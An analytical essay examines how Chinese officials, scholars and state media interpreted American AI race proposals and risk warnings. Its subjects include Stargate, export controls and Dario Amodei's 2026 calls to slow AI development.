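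| What Li and Yang ascribe to Stargate | Did the Commission recommend it? | Is it part of Stargate? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiyear government contracts for AI companies | Yes | No, private investors pay |
| The same priority as defence projects | Yes | No |
| Limits on foreign investors' board seats | Yes, for Chinese investors | No |
| New data centres | Indirectly, through the contracts | Yes |
| A framework for AI ethics | Not in its AGI proposal | No |

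Li and Yang never mention the Commission. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that they, or their Chinese sources, merged its recommendations with Trump's announcement. If so, their article is a response to the Manhattan Project proposal under another name, and it gave planners in Beijing the impression that Washington had already adopted what an advisory body had only recommended. American critics of the race feared that talk of a crash programme would spur China on, and the article suggests that such talk can have an effect even when no programme exists.

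They also blamed Stargate for tighter export controls, but the Commerce Department issued the rule they discuss on 13 January 2025, about a week before Trump announced Stargate.

Li and Yang were more trusting about safety than the facts warranted. They credited Stargate with a plan for ethical rules that would keep AI in line with human values, assess its effects on society and prevent misuse, and they described these as real goals. They also warned that the United States might cite data security and privacy as grounds for restricting Chinese companies, and might write technical standards that Chinese products could not meet. They suspected commercial motives behind such rules but did not make the same accusation about AI risk.

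Their advice resembled that of the Global Times author. They wrote that China "can borrow this model" by bringing government, companies, universities and research institutes together, and that it should spend more on basic research and computing power and try to attract AI researchers from abroad. They wanted China to follow the international frontier while taking its own "application-oriented" path, with AI used in factories, hospitals, banks and farms. They also wanted better monitoring of risks such as biased algorithms and cyberattacks. They did not ask for a Chinese Stargate or a target date for reaching AGI.

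### An older habit of copying

Chinese writers on military technology treated American plans as both a threat and a model for years before anyone proposed an AGI programme. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers all 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Most of their authors were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics.

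Many Chinese commentators discussed the "Third Offset" strategy, which the Pentagon announced in 2014. Chinese strategists saw it as an American attempt to use new technology, including AI, to stay ahead of China and Russia. One engineer at a state electronics company wrote that the leading military powers were trying to widen their lead over potential opponents, and concluded that China urgently needed to catch up. In 2016 the White House published two documents on the future of AI, and in 2017 China published its own national plan. Foreign analysts found the Chinese plan so similar to the American documents that at least one thought China was carrying out America's strategy.

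The study found considerable admiration for American work on AI, and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. It is limited evidence here because its sample ends two years before the Commission's proposal, and people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Only a few of the writers urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese military. Still, the study makes the Global Times article look less odd. These writers took the discovery that Americans wanted to stay ahead mainly as a reason to work faster, and as little evidence of whether American warnings were honest.

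### Hegemony without a safety pretext

Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, made the strongest claim about American motives. Lu Chuanying is a professor of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue is a doctoral student there. They thought American AI policy as a whole reflected a "strategic ambition" to strengthen 单极霸权, or unipolar hegemony. They do not mention the Commission, and Stargate appears only in a table.

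Lu and Cai argued that earlier American governments wanted to keep their lead, but the second Trump administration wanted to "lock in the gap" (锁死差距) so that China could never close it. They attributed this change partly to DeepSeek and other Chinese models, which had come so close to American ones that a modest lead no longer felt safe. The Biden administration had described its controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Lu and Cai thought the yard had become large as the restrictions spread from chips to cloud computing, finance and visas.

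This is a strong form of the claim about American aims, and part of the argument is hard to test. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for about 15 per cent of the revenue. That looks like evidence against a policy of locking in the gap, but Lu and Cai took it as a cleverer version of the same policy, because American chips would squeeze Huawei in its home market while the US government collected money and tracked the goods. They may be right about the effect. But if both tighter and looser controls count as proof of hegemony, no American decision on chips could count as evidence against it.

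They wrote that Biden pursued technological advantage while paying close attention to AI safety, citing his executive order, a White House memorandum on how agencies should use AI, and the new AI Safety Institute. In their account, Trump's government then put competitive advantage above safety. They quoted Vice-President Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and they called the new approach "de-ethicalisation" (去伦理化). But they noted that two later White House memoranda kept some rules on managing risk, and concluded that the administration's talk was more radical than its practice.

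In their account, Washington became more determined to dominate AI as it became less interested in safety. They attributed much of this to what they call the technological right, the officials around David Sacks. These officials believed that any safety rule imposed in advance would hand the initiative to America's rivals. This is almost the reverse of the pretext claim, because the Americans who most wanted to keep the lead thought safety measures put it at risk.

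Lu and Cai were writing about governments, but the Americans who warn most loudly about AI catastrophe mostly run or work for companies, so Lu and Cai's evidence cannot clear someone like Amodei of the charge. Some of their details are also unreliable. For instance, they attribute a February 2024 change in procurement rules to the Trump administration, when Biden was president.

They nevertheless wanted the two countries to work together on the dangers, including military AI that slips out of control, floods of fake video and audio, and AI attacks on critical infrastructure. They proposed that China and the United States set red lines for such uses, make their safety tests compatible and open an emergency channel modelled on the Cold War hotline. They expected little from official talks under Trump and put more hope in universities and companies, whose contacts had survived his first term.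 These proposals suggest that they did not think Americans had invented the dangers to keep China down.

### China's own calls for a national effort

Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist at Peking University who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, had called for something like a Manhattan Project twenty months before the Commission did. He is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets every March alongside the national legislature. At its 2023 session, he proposed that China raise the development of AGI to the level of a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite", as translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. The name refers to the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and, in 1970, its first satellite. Chinese people remember it much as Americans remember the Manhattan Project, with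 added pride that it succeeded while the country was poor and isolated.

Zhu's reasons would have been familiar in Washington. He compared AGI's influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology, and said it would disrupt military affairs, industry and how society is governed. If China developed AGI first, he argued, it would hold the "ace in the hole" of international technological competition. He pointed to Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and to American spending on university laboratories, and warned that the gap between the two countries might keep widening. He asked for research, industry and investment funds that China would control from end to end. Like Jacob Helberg on the Commission, he stood to gain from the programme he recommended, since he ran an institute devoted to AGI.

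Zhu's proposal had even less authority than the Commission's, since it was one of thousands submitted by the members of a very large body. But it shows that the idea of a national race to AGI could arise in China without the Commission. It also weakens any argument that people's warnings are insincere because they want to be first. A Chinese scientist wanted to be first too, and that wouldn't by itself prove that Chinese statements on AI safety are insincere.

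Other delegates in 2023 wanted more ordinary state help. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called for a Chinese counterpart to the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership, along with national open-source projects. Liu Qingfeng, the president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, asked for a public computing platform on Chinese hardware. Kou Gang, a professor in Chengdu, wanted emergency research projects and a network to link the country's supercomputers. All three were responding to ChatGPT, released a few months earlier.

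By January 2025 Zhu was warning against following the Americans too closely. In an interview that Yuan (2025) reported in *Song-Chun Zhu*, he complained of a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which the vast amounts of data, computing power and chips needed for AI were barriers that other countries could not overcome. He thought this narrative strengthened American dominance by discouraging investment elsewhere and drawing capital to the United States. He said China should work on better algorithms and on systems that learn a wide range of tasks from little data. His complaint comes closer to the suspicious reading than anything in the Global Times article, since it holds that the way Americans talk about AI helps keep them ahead. But it concerned American claims about what building AI requires, not American warnings about its dangers.

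Such appeals are harder to compare with the Commission's because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence or "general-purpose" AI. The American translators of the interview chose the second because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not a copy of human cognition. Zhu himself used a demanding definition, under which the system must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values. A Chinese official who calls for 通用人工智能 may mean something far more modest.

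The Chinese leadership has also used the language of national mobilisation. Lu and Cai quote Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that China should use its "new whole-nation system" for AI. The phrase means the state coordinates companies, universities and laboratories to reach a goal it has chosen. In the same sentence, Xi called for self-reliance, a focus on applications, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but he did not set AGI as the goal.

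Not every adviser wanted a race. At the political advisory body's session in March 2026, three years after Zhu's appeal, the AI scholar Wang Jian urged people to pay less attention to competition with the United States, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026). He wanted them to ask instead which country's AI contributes more to the world. He thought China could do well by that measure because it makes its AI open-source.

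## The Chinese argument that American risk warnings serve dominance

The Chinese authors who wrote about the Commission's proposal and about Stargate said almost nothing about American warnings of catastrophe. The suspicion that such warnings help to keep America in front comes mostly from other writers, who published between 2023 and the summer of 2026. None of them sets out the whole argument. Put together from its best parts, it runs as follows:

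1. The Americans who warn most prominently that AI could cause a catastrophe also want the United States to stay ahead of China.
2. The remedies they propose would hold back China and other latecomers more than the leading American firms.
3. Out of many possible risks, they stress the ones that make those firms indispensable.
4. So their warnings serve to keep America in front.

The argument can hold even if the dangers are real. A doctor who owns a pharmacy can diagnose an illness correctly and still prescribe the medicine he sells. Plenty of people want their own country to lead, and any safety rule disadvantages someone, so none of the premises is damning alone. Suspicion grows when the same people's fears, remedies and loyalties all favour the same side. But "serve" can mean either that the warnings are a pretext for pursuing dominance or that they have the effect of promoting it.

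### Wanting America first

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism, and Yao Haolong, then a master's student in international relations, wrote in *A Reshaped World?* (2023) that the United States had always "closely linked leadership in AI with the maintenance of U.S. hegemony". They thought an advantage in AI reinforces itself, because a breakthrough in algorithms or computing power speeds up work on other technologies, researchers elsewhere follow the leader's path, and the leader then writes the rules. A country that cannot buy advanced chips will struggle to catch up.

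They did not think Americans were making the dangers up. They cited Elon Musk's remark that AI brings great danger as a sign of widespread concern, and added a long list of their own worries, from leaked state secrets to mass unemployment. They advised China to seek technological leadership and the right to make rules for itself.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies discussed their article in April 2024. She wrote in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a paper with Creemers, that such pessimistic views had become more common in China since Washington began restricting exports of AI chips. The main controls date from October 2022, two years before the Commission asked for an AGI programme, so the suspicion had a source before the American race proposals.

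Americans who warn about AI's risks may disagree with their government, so its desire for dominance does not make every warning suspect. The argument needs people who both warn about the risks and want American dominance, and Chinese authors found them at Anthropic. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in the Guancha.cn interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that companies such as Anthropic, which put more weight on the safety of the most advanced models, support strict chip controls because they rank America's strategic advantage above short-term revenue. She saw a stable consensus beneath American quarrels about AI that China is the main competitor, and said Americans disagree only about how to compete and what to sacrifice.

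Anthropic had given such critics useful material in May 2026 with its paper on two scenarios for 2028. In one scenario, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, criticized the company for advising Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue. It also found the timing inexplicable. Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month and agreed to hold government talks on AI.

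One objection to this argument is that many of the Americans who most want to win the AI race are not the ones warning about AI's risks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen opposed safety regulation and named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026 that China overtaking America in AI was the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, quotes him to show how far some American politicians had politicised AI. The quotation is good evidence that Bessent wants to win, but not that he uses safety as a pretext, because a minister doing that would hardly tell the public that safety mattered less.

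Some Americans who warn about AI do not want a race. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke of potentially catastrophic risks at a meeting with American and Chinese scholars and asked governments to work together on them, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (AIIG). Max Tegmark has called the AGI race a suicide race. The claim that Americans who warn about AI want their country to lead is therefore not true in general, though it is true of Amodei and his company. Critics still have a case, since Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies and has written at length about both AI's risks and American leadership.

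### Who bears the cost of the remedies

Chip controls are the easiest remedy to attack because they are designed to hold China back. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, Tang Zhexiao and Hu Dingkun (2026) commented on Anthropic's 2028 paper in three sentences, writing that the company's case for tighter controls was essentially meant to protect its own business. They gave no evidence for this and did not discuss the dangers of AI.

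Yao Xu and Guo Borui, of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), made a more careful case, which also covers remedies that don't mention China. CGAIG's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) examined Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* a few days after it appeared. Amodei wanted a law requiring qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The law would cost Anthropic little because the company already pays for extensive testing under its own safety policy. Yao and Guo expected smaller start-ups, universities and open-source developers to face heavy new costs, which would turn Anthropic's past spending on safety into an advantage over its competitors.

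They did not apply this to Chinese companies, but it is easy to do, since anyone can download and adapt many leading Chinese models. But a threshold exempts everyone below it, which would include most universities and small firms. American law would also have little power over a Chinese lab that stayed out of the American market. The tests might well help Anthropic against some of its American rivals, but it is much less clear that they would help America against China.

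Yao and Guo's sharpest example is Amodei's proposal, in the same essay, to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They argued that the ban would apply everywhere if his framework were really about the long-term safety of humanity. They read the word "domestic" as a sign that he wanted to repair his relations with the Trump administration.

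Anthropic's conduct earlier that year is evidence to the contrary. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and it would not drop these conditions when its contract came up for renewal. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and said the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

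The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes Chinese commentators' lively interest in this dispute. Yao and Li (2026), in *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, pointed out that the company that set these limits had also supplied the first commercial language model on classified American military networks. Another article from their centre, CGAIG's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), treats the refusal as part of the company's branding. That is possible, since a reputation for principle can be worth a lot of money. But if working with the military and losing the military's business both count as marketing, it is hard to say what Anthropic could do that would look sincere.

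That second article discussed a proposal that would restrain everybody. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. It called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. Three days earlier the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, shortly after a financing round that valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the report it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The CGAIG article argued that frightening research results also advertise the company's technical strength to investors, and that a pause would keep new competitors out.

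A pause favours whoever is ahead when it begins, though if labs may still train up to an agreed ceiling, the leader is protected only until the others reach it. But Anthropic wanted the pause to bind well-funded labs in several countries on the same conditions, with compliance checks. The Fudan authors acknowledged that this would require both the United States and China to take part. Beijing could therefore refuse any terms it thought unfair, whereas nobody asked for its consent to chip controls.

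On 12 June, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the American Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might conclude they should not rely on American AI. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the reversal as part of a volatile policy that undercuts safety worldwide.

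The episode doesn't settle whether American risk warnings serve dominance. Defenders of the warnings can point out that fear of a dangerous model badly hurt an American company, and that some Americans blamed the company. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026) accused Anthropic of selfishly begging for government intervention and so damaging America's position in the AI race. The piece shared the Chinese critics' low opinion of Anthropic's motives but disagreed with them about who benefits. A Chinese critic can answer that the order was aimed at foreigners, and that Americans lost access only because of a practical difficulty. On that reading, Washington did try to keep the best AI for its own citizens in the name of security.

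### Which risks count

Dong Ting, an associate research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), began by asking why even survival can't bring people together if the threat from AI is truly existential. She pointed to a July 2025 conference in Shanghai, where Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Officials and scientists from many countries seemed to take the warning seriously, but everyone then went back to competing.

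In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argued that countries now compete to define the risk. The blast of a nuclear weapon and the indicators of climate change can be measured, but nobody can prove whether AI's greatest danger is mass unemployment, biased algorithms, a takeover by superintelligence or something nobody has thought of. Interests can therefore influence the assessment of risk, and she wrote that this turns it into "strategic gamesmanship". When Americans stress the "existential risks" of "frontier models", they draw attention to the most advanced systems, which come from Silicon Valley. The companies that build them then appear to be both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

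An idea that Huang and Yao had used two years earlier helps explain her claim. They distinguished technical power and institutional power from 话语权, usually translated as "discursive power", the ability to set the terms in which others discuss a subject. They read the Hiroshima AI Process, AI talks among the Group of Seven rich democracies, as an attempt to seize this power before others could. If a few countries decide which values AI should follow and which dangers matter, the rest will have to argue on those terms.

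Dong applied her suspicion to everybody, including China. In her account, Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthy AI because this suits their experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", and she said openly that this challenges Western dominance. OpenAI stresses alignment, and Anthropic stresses "constitutional AI", a method of training a model on written principles, because each company claims to be good at the approach it promotes. Even philosophers and economists warn about the problems they study.

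This is fair-minded, but it weakens the case against America in particular. If everyone's definition of risk suits the person who offers it, an American definition that suits Americans is no sign of unusual bad faith. The Chinese security services fit her pattern too. When the Ministry of State Security gave its own warning about AI in November 2023, it named dangers that a security ministry would expect to deal with. Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023) lists them as data theft, cyberattacks, threats to economic and military security, and "data poisoning" (corrupting the data a model learns from).

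The American part of her account has two further problems. First, Washington had stopped stressing existential risk by the time she published in September 2025. As Lu and Cai noted, Vice-President Vance had dismissed worries about safety in Paris seven months earlier. Her description fits some scientists and company heads better than it fits the government. Second, many Chinese scientists share the fear that she associates with America. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, traced such concerns in China back to the late 2010s. Chinese scientists, who gain nothing obvious from drawing attention to Silicon Valley, also signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

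Dong did not dismiss the danger, writing that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality." She wanted technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards however the risks were defined. She gave up only the goal of agreeing on a single account of the risks, and proposed that different systems of governance compete and learn from one another. Her centre, CISS, argued in 2026 that AI safety belonged on the agenda of high-level meetings between China and the United States.

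### Warnings about AI and warnings about China

Some of the harshest Chinese articles are about warnings that AI is dangerous in Chinese hands, rather than warnings that it could cause a catastrophe whoever builds it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the warning would still make sense if China had no AI industry. Hinton's warning would, but a warning that China will use language models to spread fake news would not.

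Ding Gang, a senior editor at the *People's Daily*, argued in Global Times on 6 March 2025 that Americans talk about a Chinese AI threat because they fear losing their technological leadership. His article, *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*, mocked a piece in The Economist that said China must not be allowed to dominate AI-based warfare. He compared current American policy with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. He also accused Americans of revealing how they themselves might turn AI into a dangerous weapon.

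Three weeks later, Global Times returned to the subject in *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025). Washington had just put 80 companies, more than 50 of them based in China, on an export control list, saying that they sought advanced computing technology for military purposes. American intelligence agencies had also published their annual threat assessment. The article saw a simple rule behind these moves, "China must not lead", and predicted that the restrictions would backfire as earlier ones had. Lü Xiang, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that America was panicking and that its blockades would push Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster.

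Part of the complaint is weak. The newspaper objected to the claim by American intelligence agencies that China wants to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, but China's own 2017 national plan sets that year as the target for world leadership in AI. The comparison with CoCom is better, because export controls and arguments about military danger went together then, as they do now. Lü also described AI in terms that an American warning could have used, saying that it had entered "unprecedented, uncharted territory" and was advancing faster than people had imagined.

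The government itself made a similar accusation on 27 July 2026, after reporters asked the Ministry of Commerce about American plans to investigate Chinese companies for distilling American models. The ministry accused Washington of politicising technology and trade, and of punishing Chinese companies on "various fabricated grounds". It called this a typical form of "AI hegemonism". The ministry was dismissing American claims of intellectual property theft as a pretext, however, and did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. It ended by asking for more dialogue on AI and better governance.

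The ministry's reasons deserve some scepticism. It said that Chinese and American models had appeared too close together for copying to explain Chinese progress, but a company can learn from a rival's earlier model while building its own. The ministry also said the charge had no factual basis, yet it cited American companies that call distillation a common technique and claimed that many American firms had distilled Chinese models. If distillation is normal and both sides do it, the ministry has a stronger case for complaining of double standards than for denying the charge.

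Evidence against one kind of warning is not evidence against the other, though it is easy to see why people confuse the two. Amodei gives both, sometimes in the same essay, and recommends chip controls to help with both problems. A Chinese reader who thinks the fear of China is a pretext may well suspect everything else he says too.

### Invented risks, exploited risks and lucky effects

With the two kinds of warning separated, the accusations look more modest than their headlines. The authors also rely on quite different evidence.

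| Author | Subject of the complaint | What the author alleges | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yao | American AI leadership | It supports hegemony; the dangers of AI are real | American AI strategies, limits on chips, G7 talks |
| Global Times, 6 March 2025 | Warnings about China | Fear of losing the lead, presented as a threat | CoCom, an article in The Economist |
| Global Times, 27 March 2025 | Warnings about China | A threat constructed to justify containment | Export control list, intelligence assessment |
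| Dong | Warnings about AI | Real risks, described to suit those who describe them | The terms that countries and companies prefer |
| Yao and Guo | Warnings about AI | Real concern mixed with business and political motives | Amodei's proposals of June 2026 |
| MOFCOM | Charges of distillation | Fabricated grounds for sanctions | Release dates, objections from American firms |

The Chinese authors say that Americans exploit a real risk when they warn of catastrophe from AI. Only those writing about China or stolen technology come close to saying that Americans invent a danger. Yao and Guo make the argument mildly, writing that safety claims and commercial interests are not necessarily opposed and can reinforce each other. Their point about mandatory tests is milder still, because it doesn't depend on Amodei having thought about his competitors.

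The article on the proposed pause collects several blunter accusations by Americans. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". David Sacks accused the company of using talk of risk to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called its report on self-improving AI a "bait and switch", because the evidence in it concerned programming tools that work under human supervision. Sacks opposed most regulation and Altman runs a competing company, so both had their own reasons to say this. Both were also talking about what a company stands to gain, and Sacks thought safety rules would damage the American lead. Marcus was disputing the technical evidence. The Fudan authors could use these remarks to show that some Americans doubted Anthropic's motives, but the remarks do not show that its warnings serve America against China.

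Race proposals play a small part in this argument. Huang and Yao wrote before the Commission's report and before Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Dong, the two Global Times authors and the Commerce Ministry could have cited either document but did not. They relied on export controls, sanctions, official statements and Americans' choice of words. The Global Times commentary of December 2024, by contrast, discussed the Commission's race proposal but did not mention warnings of catastrophe.

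In June 2026, Yao and Guo linked American risk warnings to the pursuit of dominance through a single text. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes catastrophic risks and calls for mandatory tests, tighter chip controls, and a coalition of democracies that would lead the world in AI. Although it does not propose a crash programme, Yao and Guo used its call for America and its allies to stay ahead to question the purpose of its safety proposals.

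## The Chinese response to Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay

In September 2026, when Amodei called for AI development to slow down, doubts like those Yao and Guo had raised in June appeared in China's state newspapers. The Global Times and China Daily accused him of using safety as a pretext to hold China back, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering". It was a rare case of Chinese newspapers making that accusation outright, and Amodei does both warn of catastrophe and want America to lead.

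Amodei published his essay during a dispute between the United States and China over distillation. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that American firms also use. According to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, the ministry also complained that the agencies were tying the interests of particular companies to national security. It threatened countermeasures but offered talks. Anthropic made its own accusations against seven Chinese labs that month, so Amodei was already a party to the dispute when he asked for action against distillation.

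The essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. Sam Altman agreed with it and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". OhmyNews points out that both men endorsed a slower pace, but neither publicly endorsed the measures against China. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* reports that President Trump rejected the idea on Sunday. The Global Times published its first commentary the same day, and the Foreign Ministry and China Daily followed on Monday.

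### The spokesman's answer

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had the most authority of those who replied and made the mildest accusation. In the English version, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests, which sounds dismissive of people who are afraid of AI.

The Chinese wording, read with the question Guo was answering, suggests that he meant narratives about a threat from China. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, reported for state television that he had criticised 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". According to UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, Reuters had asked him about the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American national security. The headline used by the state news agency, Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), is less clear, because "AI threat narratives"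 could mean narratives about threats from AI in general or from Chinese AI.

Guo did not name Amodei in his answer, and he did not call warnings about loss of control false or insincere. The next day he said that no single country or company could produce an effective solution, and called for "true multilateralism". China Review News' *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通* (2026) reports that on 28 September he said China was willing to keep in touch with Washington through channels such as a government dialogue on AI. People who quote "fearmongering" as proof that Beijing officially regards AI safety as a trick are relying on the translation.

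### The Cold War script

Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* went much further. It conceded that the essay looked like a "rational statement" about global safety, but called it a "Cold War playbook" with a "hidden agenda". It argued that the essay's true purpose was to curb China's AI through technological barriers and a monopoly on rules, preserve Washington's hegemony, and shut China out of global AI governance.

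The unsigned commentary was not a government position, but it circulated widely. The Chinese text appeared the same day in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), and foreign outlets quoted it beside Guo's answer as if the two were a joint reply. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), for example, called it an editorial and summarised it at length in Spanish.

The newspaper relied on two parts of the essay. One was the list of measures against China, which covered chips, distillation and model theft. The commentary reports this list accurately.

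The other was the remark that democracies "must not be naive", which the newspaper presented as Amodei's general attitude to China. In the essay it has a narrower meaning. Amodei wrote that controlling the pace of AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation, but that if democracies held back, believing China was doing the same, China could break the agreement and gain enough power to dominate the world. Arms control negotiators worry about the same kind of cheating. The English commentary keeps the phrase "geopolitical dominance" but leaves out the broken agreement. The Chinese commentary mentions only China using an American slowdown to get ahead.

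The Global Times commentary reports that Amodei called for a slower pace, but leaves out both of the reasons he gave: the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in its own development. It also omits his first step, in which Anthropic alone committed to admitting outside evaluators.

It also left out a sentence that would have helped its case more than the remark about naivety. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give AI developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If slowing down would hurt neither Anthropic's business nor America's strategic position, a suspicious reader could fairly ask who is expected to make the sacrifice.

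"Hidden agenda" is the weakest phrase in the commentary, because Amodei did not hide his aim. He wrote that he wanted to widen America's lead, and he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Shultz, an American journalist, also accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War, so a critic can make that charge without being a Chinese nationalist. To show that his warnings are a pretext, a critic would need evidence that he doesn't believe them, and the passages that the Global Times cited show only that he has other aims as well.

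The Global Times headline puts Amodei in the American "tech right" (科技右翼). Lu and Cai had used a similar label for David Sacks and the officials around him, so the newspaper was placing Amodei in a camp that had spent much of the year attacking him.

The newspaper agreed with Amodei about the danger. It wrote that AI had brought security risks and "the danger of technological runaway", and that these were a problem for all of humanity. It added that excluding China would make loss of control more likely.

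### Company interests

The next day, an editorial in China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, called the appeal "self-serving", according to *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The newspaper argued that chip controls had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so Americans were moving their restrictions to software. It accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their proposed coordination to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

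The comparison with a club is apt. In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards, and in his third, their governments approach China. He wrote that the steps need not come strictly in that order, but if China joined at the third step, many of the rules would already be written.

"Coordinated play" is less convincing, because the three men are competitors and Altman had publicly attacked Anthropic's approach before. They also didn't propose to exclude China permanently. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news outlet, quotes Altman saying that companies would need their government's help with international coordination. It also reports that Amodei told CBS the two countries should work together, though he wasn't optimistic that they would.

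Several specialists gave the Global Times more detailed criticism, which Sputnik republished. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found it contradictory that Amodei admitted he needed Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions meant to widen America's lead over China. This objection does not depend on Amodei's motives, and Salib has made much the same one.

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's on cost and performance and attract developers worldwide. She thought Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his own company's position. Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics programme at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look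 more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. He also complained that the essay combines safety, national security, industrial competition and business interests in one framework. He is right that these are separate questions, since a reader can accept that AI agents are getting out of control and still doubt that a chip ban would solve the problem.

The same Global Times article cited Western sources to support its case, sometimes unfairly. It counted The Atlantic among the sceptics, although the magazine had only written that some people would dismiss the essay as posturing. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya did accuse Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. But his complaint was about one company's gain, which would hurt American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

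About a week after the essay, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster CCTV, described Anthropic as an "intelligence centre". UDN's *央視「玉淵譚天」反擊 指用Anthropic等於把數據交給美國* summarises the account's evidence. Anthropic had widened the range of user data it could collect, and in June it had sent the US Senate a letter about distillation, based on 28.8 million conversations from 25,000 accounts. In July it had advertised jobs for people with intelligence analysis experience, American security clearances and, preferably, fluent Mandarin or Russian. Yuyuan Tantian concluded that the company wanted to slow others' progress while collecting data faster and more quickly gaining power to define rules and safety.

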